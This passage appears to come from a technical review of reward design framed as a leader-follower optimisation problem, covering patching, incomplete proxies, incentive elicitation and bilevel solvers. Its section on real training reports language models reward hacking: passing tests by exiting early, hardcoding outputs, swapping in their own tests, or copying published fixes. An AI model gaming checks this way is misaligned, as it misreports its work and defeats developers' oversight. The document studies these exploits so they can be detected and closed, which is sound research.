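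The original argument against patching concluded that designers should limit an AI to approved strategies. A bonus for proper cleaning is a mild version of this. When the robot must choose exactly one behaviour, a bonus of 5 for cleaning has the same effect as a penalty of 5 on every other behaviour, including those the designer has not named. If the designer instead makes every unapproved behaviour impossible, the robot cannot use a hack even if it is worth 1,000.

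A whitelist is also safer to leave unfinished. It starts with little permitted and adds behaviour that the designer has checked, so she can stop after any round and still have an acceptable agent. Patching starts with everything permitted and removes bad behaviour, so the agent may do something unacceptable until the last round. The whitelist does exclude good behaviour that the designer never thought to approve, such as the faster way of cleaning. She also still depends on her sensor, because fakes may pass as an approved category like "cleaning".

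### Proxies that leave something out

Besides being hacked, a proxy can go wrong by omitting something the designer cares about, which the agent then sacrifices. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case in a model where a state of the world is a list of L attributes. More of any attribute is better for the human, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The robot's proxy reward increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

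The example is a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The designer's utility is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy attributes, it passes through 5 units of each attribute, where her utility is 20, the highest possible. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the system continues until it has about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the others, where her utility is 14.1.

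Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This alone may not be a disaster, as 14.1 is not far below 16. Their main theorem gives conditions that guarantee one. For any utility level u, however low, suppose that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when the attributes have suitably diminishing returns. Then optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human below u, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The harm depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and on the robot pushing the proxy to its limit.

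Adding one missing attribute to the proxy helps in the example. With well-being included, the system ends with about 5.77 units of each proxy attribute and a utility of 17.3. But it still drives diversity to its minimum, and the theorem applies even when the proxy omits only one attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several procedural remedies, one of which is to make the robot keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain for the human, but they concede that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to keep constant.

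Another remedy is for the human to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This achieves nothing without further assumptions, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain proxy attributes. At each interval the human puts into the proxy the attributes for which a unit of resources would currently add the most utility. Her utility then rises at every step, provided that the robot doesn't change the world faster than she can react. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are the right proxy at the start, and she should stop the system when all four attributes reach 5.

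Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the human keeps picking the attributes she cares about most and least, and the robot trades between them while holding the others fixed, the process converges to her optimum. Unlike a designer who patches, she changes the proxy before the damage happens. This requires her to see all the attributes and know how much each matters to her, even though she can't write them all into one reward.

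### Learning the agent's own reward

A designer may know what the agent can do but not its reward. For this case, Zhang and Parkes developed the procedure in which a teacher guesses a student's reward, offers incentives based on that guess and observes the response. This is also a form of constraint generation, in which the constraints are on the unknown reward.

When the agent chooses a policy, the designer learns that no other action in any state would have served it better under the incentives on offer. Each of these facts is a linear inequality that the agent's reward plus the incentives must satisfy. The designer then looks for a reward that satisfies every inequality so far and for which some permitted incentive would produce a policy at least a small amount κ better for her than the best one seen. She offers that incentive. If the agent responds as predicted, her best result improves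 by at least κ. If it doesn't, its response adds inequalities that rule out the reward she assumed. She repeats this until no such reward is left, then returns to the incentive that worked best.

When the rounds end, the result is within κ of the best the leader could achieve with incentives that make the desired actions better than the alternatives by a margin ε. Zhang and Parkes use this margin to prove that the rounds end. An agent whose reward was close to the guessed one would have responded to the incentive in the same way, so each wrong guess rules out a small cube of rewards around it. Only a limited number of these cubes fit into a bounded space.

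That argument alone gives an enormous bound. In tests, simulated parents offered incentives to bring a child straight home from school, past a tempting park. By a rough count, more than 10⁵⁰ such cubes would fit with the settings used on a 16-square grid, but the best way of choosing guesses took fewer than 7 rounds on average. Computing time was the tighter limit, since solving a single program took about 20 seconds for 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes for 20.

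In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes explain how to do better in the worst case. If the rewards still under consideration form a convex set (one without dents or holes), the designer can guess the set's centre of mass, and a wrong guess eliminates at least 37% of the remaining volume. With 16 unknown numbers, each known at first only to within 1,000 times the required precision, about 240 guesses are enough to reach a target or show that it is out of reach. They show that the conditions for this method hold when the agent solves a linear program and the designer wants one particular decision.

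Both methods assume that the agent doesn't look ahead to later offers. Zhang and colleagues note a case in which an agent that looks ahead and is patient enough still ends up making the desired decision, because it prefers any offer to none and doesn't want the designer to give up.

The designer also needs to know the agent's possible actions and their effects. A designer who patches often knows the reward, because she wrote it, but not which policies the agent can find. Elicitation suits an agent that brings its own preferences to the task.

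### One rule from many patches

The vase example came with a proposal that the agent learn the general rule behind its patches. The hope is that, with enough varied patches, the agent could infer prohibitions nobody had written, such as one against imprisoning small children.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a related problem, in which an agent performs a series of tasks for a human and tries to surprise her as rarely as possible. After each surprise, she shows it what she would have done. The agent tries to learn the part of her reward that stays the same across tasks, so that a correction in one task carries over to the next.

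Generalising from each mistake could greatly reduce the number of corrections the designer has to make. Suppose she has 1,000 candidate rules for what is forbidden, one of which is right, and she lets the agent do something only if more than half of the remaining candidates permit it. Whenever the agent does something unacceptable, more than half of the candidates were wrong, and she discards them. This can happen at most 9 times, however many behaviours there are. The method may also forbid some acceptable behaviour.

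The calculation assumes that the right rule is on the list. If human values are as complicated as described in the original argument, the right rule may not be there, and no set of examples that people could write would cover every relevant difference between behaviours. The examples may also fit a simpler rule that the designer doesn't want. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a preference for simple rules helps in that case. But if a person presses a button to give the reward, the simplest rule that fits the evidence may be that pressing the button is good.

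Errors in a learned rule do more harm than its average accuracy suggests when an agent optimises against it. A rule that catches 99.9% of 100,000 unacceptable plans misses 100. If any of those is worth more than g to the agent, its best response is an unacceptable plan.

### Closing loopholes in real training

A designer has to find a hack before she can patch it, and the reward signal doesn't reveal it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse language models that learn from a verifier, a program that checks each answer and determines whether it earns the reward. A hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier also accepts every correct answer, the record of prompts, answers and verifier decisions would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using this record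 alone can detect hacks in general, or guarantee to reduce them without losing correct answers. The designer needs outside information, such as an audit that checks some accepted answers properly.

They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits revealed which accepted answers were wrong, and a correction pushed the model away from those, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. The researchers never repaired the verifier, so the experiment shows that observing hacks helps, but not what happens after a loophole is closed.

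In the simpler simulations, the outcome depended on how common hacks were among accepted answers at the start. At 10%, correctness improved throughout training. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. This is a reason to look for hacks early, because each one the model produces earns a reward that makes further hacks more likely.

Asking the model to identify its own hacks is not a reliable substitute for an audit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with simulated regulations, the trained model found loopholes but recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

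Once developers find a loophole, they can change the reward or the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends revising the reward when the scoring rules favour the wrong behaviour and repairing the environment when the agent exploits a bug, though it notes that the boundary between these cases is fuzzy. In the leader-follower model, repairing the environment removes a policy from the agent's options or makes that policy fail, so the same count of rounds applies as for changing the reward.

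There are many flaws to repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that, with one attack attempt per task, 23 of 100 sampled coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 accepted a wrong solution. These are probably underestimates, since a single attempt misses some exploits.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a method very close to constraint generation. One model attacks a task's verifier, another repairs it, and the attacker then tries again on the repaired version. Before accepting a repair, the system checks that known honest solutions still pass and that a fresh solver can still complete the task. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the attacking and repairing on 102 tasks from the Terminal Bench collection, and stronger models then tried to cheat. The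 table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| State of the tasks | Cheating without seeing the verifier | Cheating after reading the verifier's code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Verifier moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair based on up to 15 attacks, honest solutions checked | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
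| The same repair without those checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on a batch of attacks, as one would expect if closing one loophole exposes others that an attack on the original task wouldn't reveal. In one coding task, moving the verifier to a separate sandbox still let the agent submit its own tests in place of the real ones, so the next repair restricted which files could be transferred. The single repair without checks also interfered with acceptable behaviour, and honest success fell by 10 points.

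Most of the attacker's attempts still succeeded after the whole procedure when it could read the verifier's code. This is a demanding test, because the attacker was more capable than the model that made the repairs and was told to cheat. Zeng and colleagues did not retrain the attackers on the repaired tasks, so their results measure how many loopholes a strong model can find when asked, not how often training would lead it to find them.

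Developers have begun to use similar loops when they train models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding tasks in which agents looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. Some installed a newer release of the software and copied from it, some downloaded the project's current code, and some tried version numbers until they found a release that contained the fix. Banning one of these methods leaves the others open. The developers had a "hack agent" attack the tasks, cleaned up what it found and ran it again, until it could find no exploit in any of them. Constraint generation uses the same stopping rule, but the rule shows only that the hack agent found no exploits. A model that gets better at finding exploits during training may still find one.

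Other developers face different kinds of loophole. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model across 147 environments, and the reward hacks they describe in *Avalon-M1* include leaked reference answers, solutions recoverable from the environment and lookup tables.

Loopholes are easier to patch completely when there is a fixed list of them. For an experiment on reward hacking, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) built 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. Because the researchers had planted these loopholes themselves, they could also make a version with all of them patched, which they used to train a comparison group of models that don't hack.

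Liu and colleagues kept training their model as patches against its exploits accumulated. The number of loopholes varied widely across the five settings they ran for 100 rounds.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Real historical fixes rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% |
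| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% |

There was nearly one patch for every loophole, so each patch covered little beyond the exploit that prompted it. In the final round, none of the model's plans passed in four settings, and 17% passed in the airline setting. The zero pass rates may mean that the patches closed the loopholes, or that they also ruled out honest plans.

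Patch writers could sometimes have learned more from the plans they saw. One of the model's airline plans combined hidden-city tickets, where the traveller gets off at a connecting stop, with advice to carry only hand luggage and not link frequent-flyer accounts to unusual bookings. This plan matched nine of the ten fixes that institutions had made to the real rules, so a designer who examined each part of it could have written nine patches in one round.

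## Computing the designer's best reward

In each round of patching, the designer has to train the agent again and finds one more hack. If she can describe the agent's task well enough to predict its best response, she can look for a good reward before she trains anything. To do this, she has to solve the bilevel program itself, and the methods she can use depend on how large the task is and how much she knows about the agent.

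### Small tasks

The bilevel program is awkward to solve because one of its constraints is itself an optimization problem. In a small task, the designer can replace that constraint with conditions that hold exactly when the agent's policy is optimal. This requires the complete table of transition probabilities, the agent's reward r, the set X of permitted changes and the designer's own score u(s, a) for each visit.

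Let m(s, a) again be the agent's discounted visits, and let V(s) be the highest return available from state s. An action's shortfall is what the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

g(s, a) = V(s) − r(s, a) − x(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The agent is playing a best response if no shortfall is negative, the visits satisfy the flow equations, and the agent never takes an action with a positive shortfall. Everything here is linear in the unknowns m, V and x except the last condition, which says that m(s, a) × g(s, a) is zero. To make that linear too, the designer gives each pair of state and action a switch z(s, a), which is 0 or 1, and requires

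m(s, a) ≤ z(s, a)/(1 − γ) and g(s, a) ≤ M(1 − z(s, a)).

Setting a switch to 1 forces the shortfall to zero, and setting it to 0 forbids the action. M must be at least as large as the largest possible shortfall. If all the agent's rewards lie between 0 and R, then R/(1 − γ) is large enough.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that some unknowns, here the switches, must be whole numbers. Wu and colleagues treat their decoy problem this way. A solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the designer's utility. It then fixes switches one at a time and drops any combination whose upper limit is below the utility of the best solution found so far. It finishes with the best reward in X, which no other method in this section guarantees for a general task.

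A task with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 switches and about 10³⁰ ways to set them. Solvers skip nearly all of these settings, but the solving time still grows quickly with the size of the task, and Zhang and Parkes needed minutes for a program of this size. The method usually fails first because it needs a table of transitions, which nobody can write down for a large task. It also needs the designer's utility to be linear in m. If she pays for each bonus the agent collects, her cost contains the product of m and x, so the program is no longer linear.

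The solver chooses m as well as x, so it breaks every tie in the designer's favour. The standard solver's answers to the decoy problem could therefore do badly in the worst case, so Wu and colleagues looked for interior-point allocations.

### Tasks with a simple shape

The general problem is NP-hard because allocating a limited budget across a task can be equivalent to the knapsack problem, which asks which items to carry under a weight limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore give fast algorithms for two special types of task, with solutions that can slightly exceed the budget.

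STAR handles tree-shaped tasks, in which chance may decide the next state but only one route leads to each state. It starts at the ends of the branches and works back. For each state and each possible share of the budget, it records the highest utility the designer can get from there on, and at each branching point it finds the best way to split the share among the branches. To keep the number of shares finite, it divides the budget into small units and rounds each bonus up to a whole unit. With |S| states, rounding adds at most |S| units, so a unit of αB/|S| limits the overrun to at most a fraction α of the budget B. For example, limiting the overrun to 5% in a tree with 100 states means dividing the budget into 2,000 units. The designer does at least as well as under the best plan that stays within the budget.

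The method depends on the states forming a tree. If two routes lead to the same state, a bonus there changes the agent's choices on both, so the designer cannot plan each branch separately.

DFAR handles deterministic tasks that end after H steps. In these tasks each policy follows a single path, and the least extra reward that induces a path equals the agent's best return minus the path's return. At each step, the designer can add to the agent's reward the action's shortfall relative to the best action available, and these shortfalls add up to that difference.

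The designer then only has to find her best path among those whose return to the agent is within B of the agent's maximum. The number of paths can grow exponentially, so for each state DFAR keeps only the pairs of agent and designer returns that no other path beats on both counts. Rounding rewards to multiples of a small number ε keeps these lists short. Over H steps, the rounding error for a path can reach Hε, so a 50-step task with ε = 0.001 may need 0.05 more budget than planned. If chance affects the outcome, the designer must also fund bonuses in states that the agent reaches only sometimes, and a path's cost is no longer the difference between two returns.

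### Following the slope

For larger tasks, the designer can start from some reward and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises her utility fastest. To find that direction, she needs to know how the agent's best response shifts when the reward changes slightly. This doesn't help with an exact agent, because its best response usually stays the same as the reward changes and then jumps. At a tie, the agent has several best responses, so there is no single response to differentiate.

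An agent that values randomness has one best response to each reward, and that response changes smoothly. If the agent maximises its return plus τ times the entropy of its choices, it takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. When the designer changes x slightly, this probability changes by

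π(a | s)/τ × [change in Q(s, a) − change in V(s)].

An action becomes more likely in state s if its value rises by more than the state's value, V(s), does. The change in V(s) is the expected discounted sum of the reward changes from s onwards. This sum leaves out the agent's shift in behaviour because the agent was already at its optimum, where a small change in behaviour barely affects its value. The designer multiplies each change in probability by its effect on her utility and adds up the results to get the hypergradient.

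General-purpose bilevel methods compute the hypergradient from the second derivatives of the follower's objective and usually assume that the follower's problem is convex or satisfies a similar condition. An agent's return does not satisfy that assumption, even with regularisation. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) derived the formula above from the equation V must satisfy, using only first derivatives.

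When the regularised cleaning robot has τ = 1, equal prior weight on every behaviour, and no penalties, the slope for a hack's penalty is the hack's probability times the gap between the designer's average utility, −5.09, and her utility from that hack.

| Behaviour | Probability | Slope of designer's utility as its penalty rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hack B | 65.7% | −0.06 |
| Hack C | 24.2% | −0.02 |
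| Hack D | 8.9% | +0.26 |
| Proper cleaning | 1.2% | – |

A designer who follows the slope of her utility starts by penalising D, which is rare but harmful. A designer who patches would start with B, because that is what she mostly sees, but this would lower her utility a little, since the robot would choose D more often. Once D's penalty passes 0.39, the slopes for B and C turn positive, and the designer following the slope raises those penalties too.

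The method works only if the agent is noisy enough. With τ = 0.1, the robot cleans so rarely that none of the three slopes is larger than one ten-millionth. A designer following them would hardly move from her starting point, where she gets −5.

Researchers measure progress by ε, a limit on the expected squared length of the gradient. When ε is 0.01, the gradient's length is typically about 0.1. With exact calculations, Yang and colleagues' method needs a number of reward updates proportional to 1/ε. When the designer has to estimate everything from samples of the agent's behaviour, the method needs about ε⁻³·⁵ samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

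### Solver penalties

Another approach drops the requirement that the agent's policy be optimal and charges the solver for violating it. The designer searches over a reward change x and a candidate policy π together, and maximises

U(π) − λ × [best return under r + x − return of π under r + x].

The bracket is the value gap, the amount an agent would lose by following π instead of its best response. It is zero only if π is a best response. The weight λ sets the solver's penalty on this gap, which keeps the algorithm from relying on behaviour that the agent would not choose. The penalty is not part of the agent's reward.

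Shen and colleagues developed this method for reinforcement learning. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward until its policy is close to optimal.
2. Compare where that agent goes with where the candidate policy goes.
3. Adjust the reward and the candidate policy together.

For each state and action, the gradient of the value gap changes x in proportion to the candidate's visits minus the trained agent's, scaled by λ. The reward falls where the agent goes and the candidate doesn't, much as it does when the designer patches. It also rises where the candidate goes and the agent doesn't, and the update covers every entry at once.

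If λ is too small, the solver can report a utility that the designer can't get. Suppose the cleaning robot's three penalties can add up to at most 8.9, slightly less than the 9 needed to make cleaning tie with the hacks. The most the designer can get is then −5. But if she divides the 8.9 evenly, each hack earns the robot only 1/30 of a point more than cleaning. With λ = 100, the solver can choose cleaning as its candidate policy with a deduction of 3.3, so it reports a utility of 6.7. The real robot then picks a hack, and she gets −5 or −8. The solver's best answer drops to −5 only when λ exceeds 450.

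Shen and colleagues prove that if the designer's utility never exceeds C/2 in absolute value, λ ≥ C/δ guarantees that the solution has a value gap of at most about δ. The penalty for a larger gap would exceed C, the most she could gain by changing the policy. If her utility lies between −10 and 10 and she wants a gap of at most about 0.01, λ = 2,000 is enough.

They offer a second version, the Bellman gap, which compares the candidate's choice in each state with the best one, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. For a regularised agent, λ has to grow only in proportion to δ^(−0.5). Reducing the Bellman gap by a factor of 100 requires a λ 10 times as large, whereas the same reduction in the value gap requires a λ 100 times as large.

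A large λ slows the solver because it requires smaller steps. The solver needs on the order of λ/ε iterations, and the number of training steps for the agent in each iteration grows with log(λ²/ε). The proof requires a smooth problem and a unique best response, so it relies on regularisation, as the hypergradient does. The method is most likely to fail if the training in step 1 stops well short of the optimum, because the solver would then measure the gap against the wrong policy.

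In one of their experiments, on incentive design, the designer influenced two agents with opposed interests. The task had 10 states, and each agent had 5 actions. The agents' original rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The designer could add up to 0.2 for each combination of a state and two actions, so she had 250 incentives to set. Over five random environments, the incentives found by the solver-penalty method gave her more than either a constant incentive or an earlier method that differentiates through the agents' learning steps. In another test, with 100 states and 5 actions for each player, the leader earned more using either gap than when each player only tried to raise its own reward, and the value gap did best. Both tasks are far smaller than those a developer would train a system on for real use, and random rewards may contain few of the near-ties that make λ hard to choose.

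### Several agents, constraints and sample counts

Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, point out that that guarantee only covers convergence to a stationary point of the problem with the solver penalty in it, which need not be a stationary point of the original problem. They prove convergence for the original problem, also with two competing agents. Their solver penalty is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to its best response against the other, so it is zero only when neither can gain. The method needs about ε⁻³ samples, which matched the best rate then known for a single agent.

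*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) has since reduced this to about ε⁻² for one regularised agent. Its method also allows continuous states and a neural-network policy, whereas much of the earlier theory covered only finite tables. It updates the reward and the policy in a single loop instead of retraining the agent for every change of reward.

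Most of these results rely on regularisation to make the best response unique. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) allows each agent to have several best responses. The leader makes side payments to agents that act independently, such as passengers who each choose a ride plan, and her payoff depends on what all of them do. The algorithm treats the agents' total value gap as a constraint. It recalculates λ at every step, making it just large enough for the step to shrink the gap at a set rate, so the leader doesn't have to choose λ in advance. Wei, Han and Fu prove that the method converges to a stationary point, and in a small grid world it raised the leader's payoff while satisfying the constraint.

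Agents may also have constraints, such as a safety budget, that they must respect while maximising reward. The best response can then jump as the reward changes, even if the agent's policy is a smooth function of its parameters. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* fixes a training algorithm and evaluates the designer's objective on the policy that this algorithm returns, which avoids differentiating the best response.

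To find the slope, the method replaces each reward signal with a biased coin toss. If rewards lie between −10 and 10, a reward of 6 becomes +20 with probability 0.65 and −20 with probability 0.35, which still averages 6. The designer's choice of x then affects training only through these probabilities. She can run the training, see how well the resulting policy serves her, and adjust x to make the tosses that preceded good results more likely, without tracing how each update changed the policy. The slope estimate is very noisy, however, because every toss in a long training run contributes to it.

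| Method | Agent | Samples needed, roughly | Halving ε multiplies samples by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues | One, regularised | ε⁻² | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two competing, regularised | ε⁻³ | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | One, regularised | ε⁻³·⁵ | 11 |
| *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | One, with constraints | ε⁻⁸ | 256 |

The rates are only loosely comparable because the papers make different assumptions and don't all measure accuracy the same way. The rates also leave out constants, which can depend heavily on γ and τ.

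### Learning by trial

A designer who can't write down the task or calculate slopes can still try a reward, train the agent on it and measure the result. Sorg and colleagues found their birds' rewards this way. Each trial requires a training run, though, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of penalties. With ten possible levels per penalty, 3 penalties give 1,000 combinations and 20 give 10²⁰.

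Reinforcement learning can guide the search when the leader's choice is a rule that plays out over time, such as what to pay or charge after each follower action. The leader then becomes a learner too, and the follower is part of its environment. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) proved that this approach can fail if the follower best-responds immediately.

Their counterexample is a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each step, both players cooperate or defect. The follower gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 if the leader defects. The leader loses 1 by defecting and loses 2 if the follower defects. The leader can therefore punish the follower by defecting, but only at a loss to itself. Each player remembers only the other's last move, so apart from the opening move, the leader has four possible rules.

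| Leader's reply to cooperation | Leader's reply to defection | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | −3 |

The second rule, tit for tat, is the best. A learning leader sees defections only when it plays one of the other three rules, and against those the follower defects whatever the leader does next. Punishing a defection then gives the leader −3 for that step and not punishing gives −2, with no difference later, so the leader learns not to punish. Under tit for tat the follower never defects, so the leader gets no evidence that the threat of punishment keeps the follower cooperating. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard methods, Q-learning and policy gradient, both move away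 from tit for tat for this reason, whatever the learning rate.

A designer who let a learning system set penalties step by step would face the same difficulty. An effective penalty never has to be imposed, so the system would record the loss from imposing penalties that failed and nothing about those that worked.

The fix is to include the follower's reasoning in the leader's episode. Before play begins, the follower asks the leader what it would do in various situations, including after a defection. The leader answers each question with an action, for which it gets no reward. The follower then works out its best response, and they play the game. In a ten-step game, a leader that says it would answer defection with "defect" goes on to earn a total of 0, while one that says "cooperate" earns −20, so ordinary reinforcement learning can link the threat to its result. In experiments, the leader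 failed to learn a sensible rule when these questions were hidden from it. A search that scored whole rules rather than individual steps succeeded even with the questions hidden.

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of the error. The leader picks 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The follower asks the leader for one sample action and plays that number in the game. The leader then picks again, and its payoff is twice the follower's number minus its own. The expected payoff is 2p − p = p, so the leader should raise p. But a learner that updates only on the game itself treats the follower's number as fixed, so picking 1 appears only to lower the payoff by 1. It estimates the slope of the expected payoff in p as −1, when the true slope is +1. Updating on the leader's sample action as well adds the missing +2.

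The repair requires the leader to behave the same way during questioning as during play. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes let the leader detect which phase it was in, it answered as if it would play tit for tat and then defected throughout the game. The follower had responded to a commitment that the leader didn't keep, so the outcome was not a solution of the leader-follower game.

The leader must also receive its reward only after the follower has finished learning. Otherwise it may favour a rule that followers learn quickly over a better one that takes them longer. The follower must also start learning from scratch each round. In a simple coordination game, a follower that kept its learned behaviour between rounds could keep the leader stuck at the outcome the follower preferred. A designer who patches a reward and resumes training from the current policy, instead of from an earlier checkpoint,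 runs a similar risk.

Questioning makes episodes long, so Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained one follower in advance against many random leaders, so that it could respond to a new leader after a few questions. On 12 repeated games, the method reached or nearly reached the best outcome in about 50,000 steps, while an earlier method had reported its results after 1.28 billion steps. For an online platform that decides which sellers to display, Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead let several sellers' pricing algorithms adapt inside the leader's episode, before the leader earns any reward. The learned rules raised average consumer surplus by 8.4% over the best fixed price cap.

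Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best consistent policy in the combined problem is the leader's best commitment against the chosen model of the follower. They test only by experiment whether training finds that policy.

### Stationary points and fixed options

The mixed-integer program finds the best reward in X. The hypergradient and solver-penalty methods guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change to the reward improves the designer's utility to first order. For an exact cleaning robot with no penalties, every small change leaves hack B as the best response, so the starting reward is already stationary, even though it gives the designer 15 points less than the best reward. The regularised robot with τ = 0.1 has nearly the same problem, because its slopes are small enough to meet any practical value of ε. A designer can try several starting points, or begin with a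 noisier agent and reduce τ gradually, but the theorems don't guarantee that either will reach the best reward.

If the agent can have several best responses, the stationary point is usually a stationary point of the optimistic problem. Wei and colleagues say this is true of their own method, which optimises both the payments and the agents' policies for the leader. Regularisation removes the ties, but the answer is then correct only for an agent with the assumed amount of randomness.

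All these methods also take as given the designer's options and some description or simulation of the agent's options. Suppose the designer writes the exact program for the cleaning robot but leaves out hack D because she doesn't know about it. The solver sets penalties of, say, 4.1 on B and 3.1 on C, and correctly finds that in this model the robot cleans and she gets 10. The real robot chooses D, and she gets −8, as she did after two rounds of patching. Using the solver saved her two training runs, but she still has to find D.

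## Language models: choosing the reward model as leader

For a language model trained on human feedback, a formula gives the best response to any reward, so the designer can search for a good reward without training an agent for each candidate. The designer fixes the reward model r, and the language model responds as a regularised agent, maximising its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The KL term keeps the model fluent and close to the kind of answers that the reward model has learned to judge. For a prompt x, the best response gives each answer y the probability

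π(y | x) = base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. No other policy is a best response. If two different policies tied for best, a mixture of them would earn their average reward at less than their average divergence, so it would beat both.

Ties between answers are also harmless. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the odds between two outputs as their odds under the base model times e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), so answers with equal rewards keep their original odds. Errors in the reward model directly affect the trained model's behaviour. If the base model is equally likely to give two answers, β is 1, and the reward model scores the worse one 2 points higher, the trained model prefers the worse one by about 7.4 to 1.

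### Exaggerating a preference

In Wang and colleagues' game, the leader has a model r_U of the user's utility but can give the language model any reward between 0 and a bound B. In their first example, the base model answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2, and β is 1. If the leader uses the user's true utility as the reward, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an expected utility of 1.23. Rewarding the left-leaning answer with 0 and the neutral one with 3 raises these figures to 69% and 1.69.

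Exaggeration helps because the KL term pulls the model back towards the base model. With only two answers, the designer could get the same result by using the true utility as the reward and cutting β to a third, because the rewards and β affect the result only through the reward gap divided by β. With three or more answers, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter.

The slope of the user's expected utility with respect to the reward for answer y is

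(π(y | x)/β) × [r_U(x, y) − average r_U under π].

The designer gains by raising the reward of every answer that is better than the current average and lowering the others, until each reward reaches B or 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward therefore has a threshold m(x) for each prompt, with answers whose utility is above m(x) getting B and those below it getting 0. The threshold must equal the user's expected utility from a model trained on that same reward.

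Suppose the base model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the user values them at 0, 2 and 3, B = 2 and β = 1.

| Rewards for the three answers | Resulting probabilities | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 70.0%, 20.0%, 10.0% | 0.70 |
| 0, 0, 2 (favourite only) | 42.7%, 12.2%, 45.1% | 1.60 |
| 0, 1.33, 2 (utility scaled to fit the bound) | 31.9%, 34.5%, 33.6% | 1.70 |
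| 0, 2, 2 (threshold) | 24.0%, 50.7%, 25.3% | 1.77 |

Rewarding only the favourite fails the self-consistency test because the middle answer gets no reward, even though its utility of 2 is above the average of 1.60. In a five-answer example from Wang and colleagues, rewarding only the favourite gives the user 1.06, compared with 1.39 under their method, because the base model rarely produces the favourite.

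To find the threshold, they define

F(m) = average over base-model answers of w × (r_U − m),

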